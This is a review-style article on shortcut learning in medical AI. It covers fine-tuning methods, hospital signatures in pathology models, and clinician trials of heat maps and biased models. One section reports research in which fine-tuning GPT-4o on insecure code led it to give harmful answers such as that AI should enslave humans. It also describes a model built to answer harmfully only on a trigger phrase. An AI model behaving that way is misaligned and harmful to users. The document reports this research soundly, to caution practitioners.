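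A foundation model needs fewer examples, which can even make shortcuts more likely. A random sample of 100 images from the invented hospital's archive would contain about 20 collapsed lungs, and only four of them would lack a drain. In training, only those four images would show that collapsed lungs occur without drains.

### What each method of fine-tuning can change

The fine-tuning method that takes the least computation freezes the foundation model and trains only a new final layer. In its simplest form, this layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It can give the drain a large weight if the features encode it. The layer cannot change the features, so if they don't encode a faint line near the ribs, no number of labelled examples will make it respond to that line, and the drain may be the best evidence left.

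Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to some of the layers. Suppose a layer has a table of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, about a million in total. LoRA with a rank of 4 learns one table of 1,024 by 4 and another of 4 by 1,024, multiplies them together, and adds the product to the original table. That takes 8,192 trainable numbers, and the correction can alter the layer's output in at most four independent directions. This tightly limits how much the model can learn, but it may need only one direction to use a drain as a shortcut.

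Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, so it can build features the original model lacked for detecting the faint line. It can also strengthen the features that detect drains and weaken others that would have been useful at another hospital. Partial fine-tuning, which updates only some of the original layers, falls between these extremes.

The evidence does not support a simple rule that changing more weights carries more risk. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, which covers 705 studies, found no consistent ranking among these methods. It describes a comparison in which Enda and colleagues classified brain tumours with a pathology model called UNI. The frozen and fully fine-tuned versions did about equally well on local slides, but the frozen one did better on slides from outside. Nouyed and colleagues saw a larger difference with RETFound, a model for retinal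 images. Updating its last two blocks of layers instead of leaving it frozen lowered the AUROC from 0.933 to 0.869 on one dataset and from 0.799 to 0.595 on an external one.

Other results point the other way. Campanella and colleagues fine-tuned a whole pathology model to predict a lung-cancer mutation. Its AUROC was 0.847 internally, 0.870 at outside centres and 0.890 in a prospective trial that did not affect patients' care. Huix and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat a frozen model on four datasets, but they had no external data.

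None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shortcuts. A fully fine-tuned model can do worse elsewhere because it memorised a small dataset or lost useful features, without relying on a shortcut. Only 173 of the 705 studies (24.5%) had confirmed external validation, so most could not have revealed a cue specific to one hospital.

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology offers more direct evidence. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which gives each laboratory's slides distinctive traits. In June 2026 a team from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, the pathology company Aignostics and other institutions published PathoROB, a benchmark that uses about 100,000 small image patches from 34 medical centres to measure how strongly foundation models respond to these traits. The team tested 20 foundation models and could identify which hospital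 a patch came from with 88–98% accuracy using the models' features.

That shows only that the features encode the hospital. PathoROB's robustness index measures how much tissue type, rather than hospital, determines which patches the model represents as similar. Among the patches with the closest features to a given patch, the index counts those with the same kind of tissue from another hospital and those with different tissue from the same hospital. The score is the first group's share of the two combined, so 1 is ideal and 0.5 means that tissue and hospital matter equally. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate-cancer benchmark that appeared before the journal version of the PathoROB study, reports that the PathoROB team's scores for 20 models ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

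Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation of 0.692). Broad pretraining therefore seems to help, though other differences between large and small models could also explain the correlation.

To test whether diagnostic models use the signature, the PathoROB team trained them on data in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated to varying degrees. The models made more errors as the correlation increased. One model confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the training data had associated with healthy tissue. An earlier paper, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), had also traced wrong cancer-type predictions to models confusing a patch with other kinds of tissue from the same hospital. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the features for each hospital reduced the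 problem in PathoROB but did not eliminate it.

Fine-tuning can also remove much of the signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) updated the weights of ten pathology models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. All ten models improved, and their average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87.

The change was clearest in a model called Phikon-v2. The team took lymph-node patches from five Dutch hospitals that had not contributed to the fine-tuning and grouped them automatically by the model's features. Before fine-tuning, the groups partly matched the hospitals and were unrelated to the presence of cancer. Afterwards, they largely matched the presence of cancer and were almost unrelated to the hospital.

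Deeper fine-tuning is therefore not always more prone to shortcuts. The training objective matters at least as much as the number of weights that training can change. Shallower methods have reduced the signature too. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a low-rank correction on heavily altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* also describes ScanGen, in which Carloni and colleagues froze the foundation model and trained a small network on top of it to produce matching features when the same specimen was scanned on different machines. Predictions of a lung-cancer mutation then varied about a third as much between scanners, and the AUROC rose from 0.738 to 0.768.

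All these teams set out to suppress the signature. A pathologist who fine-tunes every weight on her own diagnoses does nothing to suppress it, and if most of her cancer cases come from one laboratory, training will reward the model for using it. She can start from one of the two more robust models that Filiot and colleagues released, but the model could still learn from her data to associate any remaining signature with the diagnosis. One of the ten models, the original Phikon, reached only 0.244 on the lymph-node patches even after fine-tuning.

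Improving robustness may also slightly reduce performance. Filiot's team reports no trade-off between the two, which is true of the overall scores, but four of the ten models got slightly worse at classifying patches with a newly trained final layer. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that the index rose by 0.048 to 0.366, but that on one dataset the features grouped patches of the same class slightly less well.

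### A shortcut can sit in the final layer

Kina and Petersen tested whether a model that relies on a cue can still detect the disease. They used chest X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs usually appeared together, then tested the model on two sets. In the aligned set, every image with a collapsed lung showed a drain, and no other image did. In the misaligned set, drains appeared in all the images without a collapsed lung and in no others.

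An ordinary network, pretrained on everyday photographs and then fully fine-tuned, reached an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned set and 0.23, far below chance, on the misaligned set. This means that in about 77% of pairs in the misaligned set, the model ranked a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung above a patient with an untreated collapsed lung.

The researchers then corrected the scores without retraining the network. They reason that ordinary training adjusts a model's scores to the share of patients in each group who have the disease. Suppose 75% of the training patients with a drain have a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. The model gives a patient with a drain a score of 0.6 and a patient without one 0.4. As odds, these scores are 1.5 and 0.67, and the odds of disease in the two groups are 3 and 0.33. Dividing each patient's odds by their group's odds gives 0.5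 and 2, or probabilities of 0.33 and 0.67. The patient without a drain now ranks higher, because 0.4 is high for patients without a drain and 0.6 is low for patients with one.

Kina and Petersen fitted their correction to validation data instead of applying this formula directly, but the principle is the same. Their correction raised the AUROC on the misaligned set from 0.23 to 0.73. This kind of correction shifts one group's scores relative to the other's and normally preserves the order within each group, so it cannot teach the network to recognise collapsed lungs. The network must already have been using some evidence from the lung, but the drain's effect on the scores outweighed it.

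The correction also lowered the aligned score from 0.995 to 0.73, so here too an internal test would favour the wrong model.

The experiment included two frozen medical foundation models, MedImageInsight and MedSigLIP. They did better overall than the ordinary network, but correction still improved them. A classifier built on MedImageInsight was overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about those without, even though only its small final part was trained.

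The figures are rough because the test used only 100 images. Another model produced most of the drain labels, and the team kept only images that it labelled with high confidence. This may have favoured obvious drains and made the shortcut easier to learn. The method also repairs shortcuts but does not detect them. Someone has to suspect that the model is relying on drains, label them in the validation data, and record whether each new patient has one.

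### Reading the shortcut from the weights

If a shortcut sits in the final layer, it may be possible to find it there before the model fails. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) introduces a method for this called BEE. BEE needs a foundation model such as CLIP, which was trained on images and text together and gives a picture of a fire truck and the words "fire truck" similar features.

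BEE sets each label's initial weights in a new final layer to the features of the label's name, so the weights for "fire truck" initially represent the meaning of those words. Training then moves the weights towards whatever distinguishes the images with that label. If many of the fire-truck photographs include firefighters, the weights move towards "firefighter".

To find which concepts the weights have moved toward, BEE collects words and phrases from automatically generated captions of the training images. It uses a language model to remove those that belong to the labels themselves. It scores each remaining phrase by how closely the phrase matches one label's weights, minus how closely the phrase matches the weights of the label it fits least. It then lists the phrases that score well above the rest.

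The team applied this to ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 labels, and checked some of the suggestions on artificially generated pictures. The model correctly labelled all 1,000 plain pictures of a peafowl. When firefighters appeared beside the bird, it labelled only 5.3% of the pictures correctly and 93.4% as "fire truck", although there was no fire truck. The same pictures misled other networks trained on ImageNet, to very different degrees. Păduraru and colleagues think the shortcut came mainly from the ImageNet data and not from CLIP's pretraining, because those other networks did not start from CLIP.

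BEE's main advantage is that it does not need exceptions in the data. In one experiment, the team removed every photograph of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water from the training and validation data, so no remaining image could reveal a reliance on the background. When they then penalised the model for using the cues BEE had listed, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour was the label and gender the cue, the same procedure raised it only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

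The medical test was small and used text. The team trained a classifier to tell whether notes on chest examinations reported an abnormality, and BEE linked the phrases "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the answer "no finding". Adding "chest examination" to every note reduced the share of abnormal notes that the classifier caught by 2.2%, a far smaller drop than in the peafowl pictures.

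A list of suspicious phrases suits a domain expert better than a table of weights, and a radiologist would immediately see why "chest tube" was on it. But BEE can list only cues that a caption mentions and a text encoder understands. It could plausibly name a drain, but no ordinary phrase describes the patterns a particular scanner leaves in its images. Its automatic filter also has to identify which phrases belong to the diagnosis, and in medicine that requires a doctor. The experiments did not examine whether specialists could use BEE's output.

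### Artefacts in clinical notes

Text has equivalents of the side marker. Hospital staff write notes from templates with standard headings, separators and stock sentences, and a template may be more common on a ward with sicker patients. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) tried to stop language models from using such artefacts during fine-tuning. They used their method, CAST, to predict which patients would die within 30 days of leaving hospital, using 49,832 discharge notes for patients who had been in intensive care. About 1,830 of the notes were for patients who died.

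CAST first trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal numbers as thousands of features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes each more likely to correspond to something a person can name, such as kidney failure or a line of dashes. Another language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and labels the feature. If it labels a feature as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality in each of three separate runs, CAST subtracts that feature from the original model's internal numbers while the later layers train.

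The results were mixed. With the encoder ClinicalBERT, one version of CAST raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858, but simply deleting the identified artefacts from the notes before training reached 0.855. With Clinical-Longformer, which reads longer passages, some versions of CAST had a slightly lower AUROC than ordinary fine-tuning. On ClinicalBERT, blocking artefact features improved predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse, which is better evidence that the labels are meaningful.

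The main reason for removing artefacts is to help the model work at other hospitals, but the study could not test this because all its notes came from one institution. No clinicians checked the feature labels either. A doctor might have questioned the feature labelled "discharge mentions", which was among those that most strongly lowered the predicted risk but could reflect the style of the note as easily as the patient's recovery.

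### General-purpose models can answer without the image

A specialist might instead start from a large general-purpose model, trusting its high scores on medical benchmarks. *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, stress-tested such models. The test covered six models, including GPT-5, on six benchmarks, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025). The preprint (Gu, 2025) reports that leading systems often gave the right answer even after the researchers removed key inputs. Small changes to the prompt could also disrupt their answers, and the systems produced convincing but flawed explanations.

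A model that answers a question about an X-ray without seeing the X-ray must be using something else, such as the wording of the question, the answer options or its knowledge of which diseases are common. This isn't always a fault, since a good doctor can sometimes guess the diagnosis from the patient's history, but it makes a high score on an image benchmark weak evidence that the model can read images. Clinicians working with Gu's team also found that the benchmarks differ widely in what they measure.

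Newer models have superseded those in the study. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes another Nature Medicine paper that used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The older models' error rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the benchmarks have the same weakness even when a better model is tested on them.

### Fine-tuning can change behaviour outside the task

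Fine-tuning a language model can also cause misgeneralization that doesn't depend on a cue in the input. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time on a set of unrelated open-ended questions.

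Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect later that year with bad medical advice. Some of their fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to general questions up to 40% of the time. Low-rank adaptation did not prevent the effect, since a single correction of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause it. Researchers at OpenAI then found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the change, though this requires someone to notice the change first.

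These teams deliberately chose harmful training data, so their results do not show that a hospital's ordinary records would have the same effect, but they do show that a test limited to the task can miss a large change. Betley's team also trained a model that gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. A specialist who fine-tunes a model to answer medication questions will naturally test it on more medication questions, which would not show how it now responds to a patient who asks about something else.

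## Can people recognise a shortcut from a model's explanations?

Test scores reveal a shortcut only if the test data include enough cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. An explanation seems like a more direct check, because a doctor who sees what the model responded to can judge whether it makes medical sense. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

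People can recognise a shortcut from a model's explanation only if the explanation reflects the cue the model is using and they see that using it is a problem. Experiments have found failures of both kinds.

### How the explanations work

The simplest heat maps use gradients. For each pixel, the method measures how much the score for a label such as "collapsed lung" would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. SmoothGrad reduces the noise in these maps by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with random variation added. Integrated gradients starts from a black image, gradually brightens it into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. Guided backpropagation ignores negative contributions while tracing the score back through the network. Grad-CAM uses the features in a late layer instead of single pixels,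 so its maps are coarser. LIME, which doesn't need gradients, alters different parts of the image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to estimate each part's contribution.

All these methods highlight locations in an image, so a radiologist cannot tell from a bright patch over a collarbone whether the model responded to the bone's density, its position or some text printed on top of it.

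Concept scores test a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names. The best-known method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test "chest drain", a user collects images with and without drains, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by their features at one of the network's layers. The classifier's weights, v, point in the direction of "more drain". For each collapsed-lung image, TCAV then calculates the gradient, g, of the "collapsed lung" score with respect to the same features. If g · v is positive, a small step towards "more drain" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of collapsed-lung images for which g · v is positive. Any collection of images gives a direction, even if it is meaningless, so users repeat the procedure many times and check that the result is statistically significant.

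The radiologist could recognise the shortcut from a high score for "chest drain", but she would get that score only if she thought to test for drains. She would also need access to the network's internal numbers, which a platform that returns only predictions does not provide.

Influence rankings list the training examples that mattered most for a prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image would change if the model were retrained with more weight on one training image, which avoids actually retraining it for every training image. The estimate is −a · H⁻¹b, where a is the gradient of the loss on the test image with respect to the model's parameters, b is the same gradient for the training image, and H describes how the loss curves as the parameters change. A negative result means that more weight on the training image would reduce the loss on the test image. If the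 top-ranked images for an X-ray with a drain all show drains too, a radiologist might notice the pattern. However, the estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks.

### The case for explanations

In the most famous demonstration, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in 2016 to show that an image model was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* recounts that the model's results were reasonable, so its accuracy gave little reason for suspicion.

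*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Examination of how the model worked showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. A doctor can see why at once, because people often call a priest when they already expect the patient to die. The model would go wrong if visiting habits changed. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tumour tissue, detailed heat maps helped researchers find and remove several kinds of bias in their data. DeGrave's team also used heat maps to find its first candidate cues in the COVID-19 models.

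The wolf and priest examples are unusually easy. Snow can fill much of a photograph, and people can tell without training that it is not part of the wolf. The priest's visit was a named variable in a table, so no one had to interpret a coloured patch. Published demonstrations also overrepresent successes, because a team that misses a shortcut in its heat maps does not know it has anything to report. A fairer test uses models with shortcuts that the researchers know about but have not revealed to the participants.

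### Planting a cue and looking for it

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such models for *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, the models sorted children's hand X-rays into five age groups. The team pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of the pre-puberty group, so that the models could identify that group by the tag. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. The team repeated the exercise with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

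To check that a model used the planted cue, the team defined a "spurious score". They took images that had no tag and that the model did not classify as pre-puberty, then added the tag. The score is the share of these images that the model then classified as pre-puberty. The team counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three cues and every label.

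These cut-offs leave out medium-strength shortcuts, which may be common in practice. The surgical ink in Winkler's experiment is an example. Assuming the ink corrected none of the network's earlier false alarms, it changed the answer for 41 of the 90 harmless moles that the network had judged correctly without ink, a score of about 0.46. The planted shortcuts were stronger, so they should have been easier to find.

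The researchers then compared heat maps from the two kinds of model in three ways:

- **Known cue.** On images with the tag, they compared the shortcut model's heat map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. High similarity is good, because someone who suspects the tag can confirm it.
- **Unknown cue.** On images without the tag, they compared the shortcut model's map with the normal model's. High similarity is bad, because someone who happens to look only at such images will see nothing unusual.
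- **False alarm.** On images with the tag, they compared the normal model's map with the shortcut model's. High similarity is bad here too, because the map would cast suspicion on a model that ignores the tag.

They measured similarity with an index and, as a rule of thumb, treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four heat-map methods on the hand X-rays.

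| Measure | Desirable result | Hospital tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heat maps marked the tag fairly well when the model used it, but they also tended to mark it when the model did not. They largely missed the blur. Guided backpropagation scored highest on the known tag but worst on the other two measures. Earlier research found that maps from methods of this type barely depend on the network's later layers, so a sharp picture of the tag may reveal little about what the model learned.

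The similarity scores for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 for the tag, which is weak similarity by the team's own rule, so the two models' heat maps differed even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps would not alert a user to an unknown tag. The scores alone do not establish this, but it is plausible because a doctor with a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

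When the team tested for each shortcut, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did not reliably detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than heat maps. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the shortcut models did not differ significantly from those of the normal ones. So a radiologist who checked every structure she uses to judge a child's age would have found nothing wrong. The team also tried ACE, which uses segments of the images as concepts, so nobody has to name them in advance. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images the team tried, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

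Influence rankings did better on the blur. For test images with any of the three cues, the shortcut models' top-ranked training images contained that cue more often than the normal models' did. But users have to start from an image with the cue and notice what the top-ranked images share. A common summary figure, the share of top-ranked images with the same label as the test image, could even mislead them. A high value normally suggests that the model has learned sensible similarities, but the figure rose in the shortcut models because all the training images with the cue had the same label.

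### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations on 200 people. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend deploying a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influence rankings or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions.

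| Median rating | Normal model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who had not been warned did not conclusively reject the shortcut model with any of the methods. Those who had been warned rejected it only with TCAV, giving it a median rating of 2. TCAV may have helped more because its charts name the cue, whereas viewers of a heat map have to work out what the highlighted area means.

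In the uninformed group, the median rating with SmoothGrad and TCAV was one point lower for the shortcut model than for the normal model, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4. These explanations seem to have made people less sure about the shortcut model without persuading them to reject it. Influence rankings did not help people tell the models apart, since both got a 3.

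Adebayo's informed group resembles specialists who already suspect the right cue. A radiologist who knows her archive could probably name drains or hospital tags herself, and the results suggest that TCAV could then help her judge the model. The results do not show how often specialists would think of the right cue. The study used dog breeds, which require no medical knowledge, and the participants were not assessing data from their own profession. The medians also combine people who had trained a model with people who had not, so they do not show whether machine-learning experience helps. None of the participants had built the model, so they could not recall how the data were collected or run further tests of their own.

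### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states in a randomised trial, published in JAMA in December 2023. Each participant saw descriptions of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

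The clinicians assessed two patients without AI predictions, as a baseline, and six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the last patient, the clinicians were given advice from an imaginary colleague.

The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes what the biased models relied on. One always gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, another of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third of COPD if the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses were standard.

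| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | 63.9% |

Biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from the baseline without AI, or by 9.1 points when the clinicians also saw heat maps. The difference of 2.3 points (calculated before rounding) was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may have reduced accuracy slightly or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would be less accurate than with no AI.

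The University of Michigan explains that, to produce the heat map for pneumonia, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it as a pneumonia model. The map highlighted bones outside the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious errors and stop relying on the predictions. But the clinicians' accuracy fell, mainly because they accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have.

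Lack of warning may be part of the reason. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased by patient characteristics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. But a warning might not have been enough. When Adebayo's participants were shown heat maps, they gave the shortcut model the same median rating whether or not they had been told about possible cues. AuntMinnie also quotes an editorial published with the trial, which argued that time pressure on clinicians would probably make such errors worse.

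The heat maps were also limited because they showed only location. A radiologist can see that a map highlights bone, but she has to infer that the model is responding to age. A filter that alters the whole X-ray, like the blur in Adebayo's experiment, has no particular location to highlight.

Jabbour's trial tested how clinicians diagnosed individual patients, which is different from judging whether a model is fit for use. The researchers did not count how many clinicians worked out what the biased model relied on, and some may have found a heat map odd without knowing what to do about it. Clinicians also had little chance to spot a pattern from three patients. Someone preparing a model for deployment could compare a few hundred patients and see that the model gives everyone over 80 a high probability of pneumonia. The clinicians had not built the model and knew nothing about its training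 data, while a specialist who assembled the dataset might remember that it contained few healthy people over 80. The trial also used a web survey, and the participants' median age was 34.

### Explanations that doctors like

Later studies suggest that clinicians' approval of an explanation does not reliably indicate whether the explanation protects them from errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. The largest had 118 participants, so the review does not include Jabbour's trial, which was larger. Heat maps and similar methods appeared in 37 of the studies, and Grad-CAM was the most common single technique.

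Clinicians generally found the explanations clear and reassuring. Of the 33 studies that measured understanding, 25 reported a benefit, as did 24 of the 33 that measured trust. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

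Ud Din and colleagues count 23 positive results out of 34 for diagnostic accuracy, but this figure overstates how much the explanations helped. In one of the positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans, and their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. Most of the gain came from the predictions, and the 0.8 points added by the heat maps were not statistically significant. When the heat maps led a surgeon to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw predictions and Grad-CAM maps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses.

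The review discusses two experiments that are closer to the problem of shortcuts but does not include them in its count. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand, so a faulty heat-map algorithm cannot explain this result. The other experiment tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

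Doctors can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. When 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of output, they often rated their understanding as better than it was. A specialist working alone with a code-free platform may have nobody to correct her if she misreads a heat map.

Specialists sometimes object to heat maps. In *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's heat maps 45.8% of the time and agreed with them perfectly only 22.2% of the time. But if nearly half of all heat maps look wrong to an expert, one odd map is weak evidence of a shortcut. The expert would need to know how often the maps look wrong for a model that works properly.

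Other kinds of explanation look more promising in the review, though the evidence is thin. When one study showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten clinicians saw arguments for and against a diagnosis and became better at judging when to trust the AI. On prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly, while seven in a separate study responded well to explanations based on medical concepts. The review's highest-ranked evidence favours counterfactual images over heat maps, but the 118 participants were not experts.

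The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. They sorted the results into six outcomes (understanding, trust, decisions, usefulness, preference and safety), none of which was the ability to detect that a model relies on the wrong cue. The review therefore supports doubts about heat maps as a safeguard, but it provides little evidence about how well a specialist would do if she deliberately looked for a shortcut.

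### What radiologists expect from explanations

Many radiologists seem to share these doubts. Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees from hospitals in one metropolitan area for *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*. About half had no significant experience with machine learning. Forty-two of the 46 considered explainability necessary for trust, and most wanted heat maps showing which parts of an image the model uses.

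Bias in the data or training was a major concern for 86% of the senior radiologists, who had more than ten years of experience, but for only 45% of the trainees. Only half of the senior group thought an explainable model would be better at revealing bias, and the other half were unsure. The senior group had about 14 people, so these percentages are rough.

Their other answers suggest that radiologists do not regard explanations as the main safeguard. Most said their practice could adopt a model without explanations if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Of all respondents, 78% considered external validation crucial, and 74% considered prospective validation crucial, which tests a model on new patients as they arrive. A survey of opinions cannot show whether these radiologists would find a shortcut, but the experimental evidence supports their priorities more than it supports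 the regulators' hopes.

When a model contradicted their own diagnosis, 16 trainees and 10 senior radiologists said they would study its explanation. This sensible habit would miss many shortcuts. If a model identified collapsed lungs by the drains used to treat them, it would agree with the radiologist on every treated patient, so she would have no reason to examine the explanations that might highlight the drain. On an untreated patient, the model would miss the collapsed lung and she would study its explanation, but the image would contain no drain to highlight.

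### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Doctors who miss a problem in an explanation might still notice it when their patients' outcomes contradict the model. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, though without explanations or a real model. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

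In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct answer was 0.

| | Label: highly sensitive | Label: barely sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Drug works: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
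| Drug works: judged effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Drug useless: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug useless: judged effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels in both experiments and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first, their average estimate for the "barely sensitive" group was almost exactly right, and the label mainly inflated their estimate for the other group. In the second, they also judged that an ineffective drug had a substantial effect. An earlier study by the same research team found the same pattern in members of the public.

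The physicians' own choices limited the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so a typical physician saw only about three patients in that group go without the drug, far too few to estimate how many would have recovered without treatment. A hospital that acts on a model's predictions can have the same problem, because the predictions influence which patients get further tests and therefore which errors are found.

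Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly reasonable. The disease was unfamiliar, and nobody told the physicians whether the AI system had been validated, so they may have assumed it had. The participants came from an online survey platform and reported their own profession. A specialist who trained the model herself would know more about its limits, and real patients come with histories and test results that could raise doubts. But she would also have to track outcomes across many patients while doing other work, whereas the physicians in these experiments saw each result immediately after their decision.

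## Which held-out data expose a shortcut?

In experiments, neither heat maps nor feedback from individual patients reliably alerted doctors to a faulty model, so the test score is the main safeguard. The shortcuts it can expose depend on which data are held out. These can be random images, all images from some patients, data from later periods, all data from some hospitals or devices, or cases in which the cue and the label disagree. Options later in this list generally break more of the spurious correlations in the training data and take more effort to arrange.

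### Random images

Code-free platforms hold out random images by default, and the resulting scores can be misleading. Two pathologists at the University of Bern, Jungo and Hewer (2023), showed this in *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*. They tested Google AutoML and Microsoft Custom Vision on pictures of stained brain tissue, taking up to 14 pictures of each case (one patient's specimen). The paper does not describe their machine-learning background, so it shows what pathologists can find out with these platforms, but not what a typical newcomer would.

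A negative control used 500 images of a single kind of tumour, labelled by whether the accession number was even or odd. A laboratory assigns this serial number when a case arrives, and it is unrelated to how the tissue looks, so the score should have been about 50%. Google's platform reported 80.8% and Microsoft's 78%. If Google held out its usual tenth of the images, the test set had about 50, and chance would rarely produce a score above 64%.

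| Task | Google's own score | Microsoft's own score | Correct on new cases, Google | Correct on new cases, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma or brain metastasis | 98.4% | 96.9% | 95–96% of gliomas, 95–98% of metastases | 98% of gliomas, 97% of metastases |
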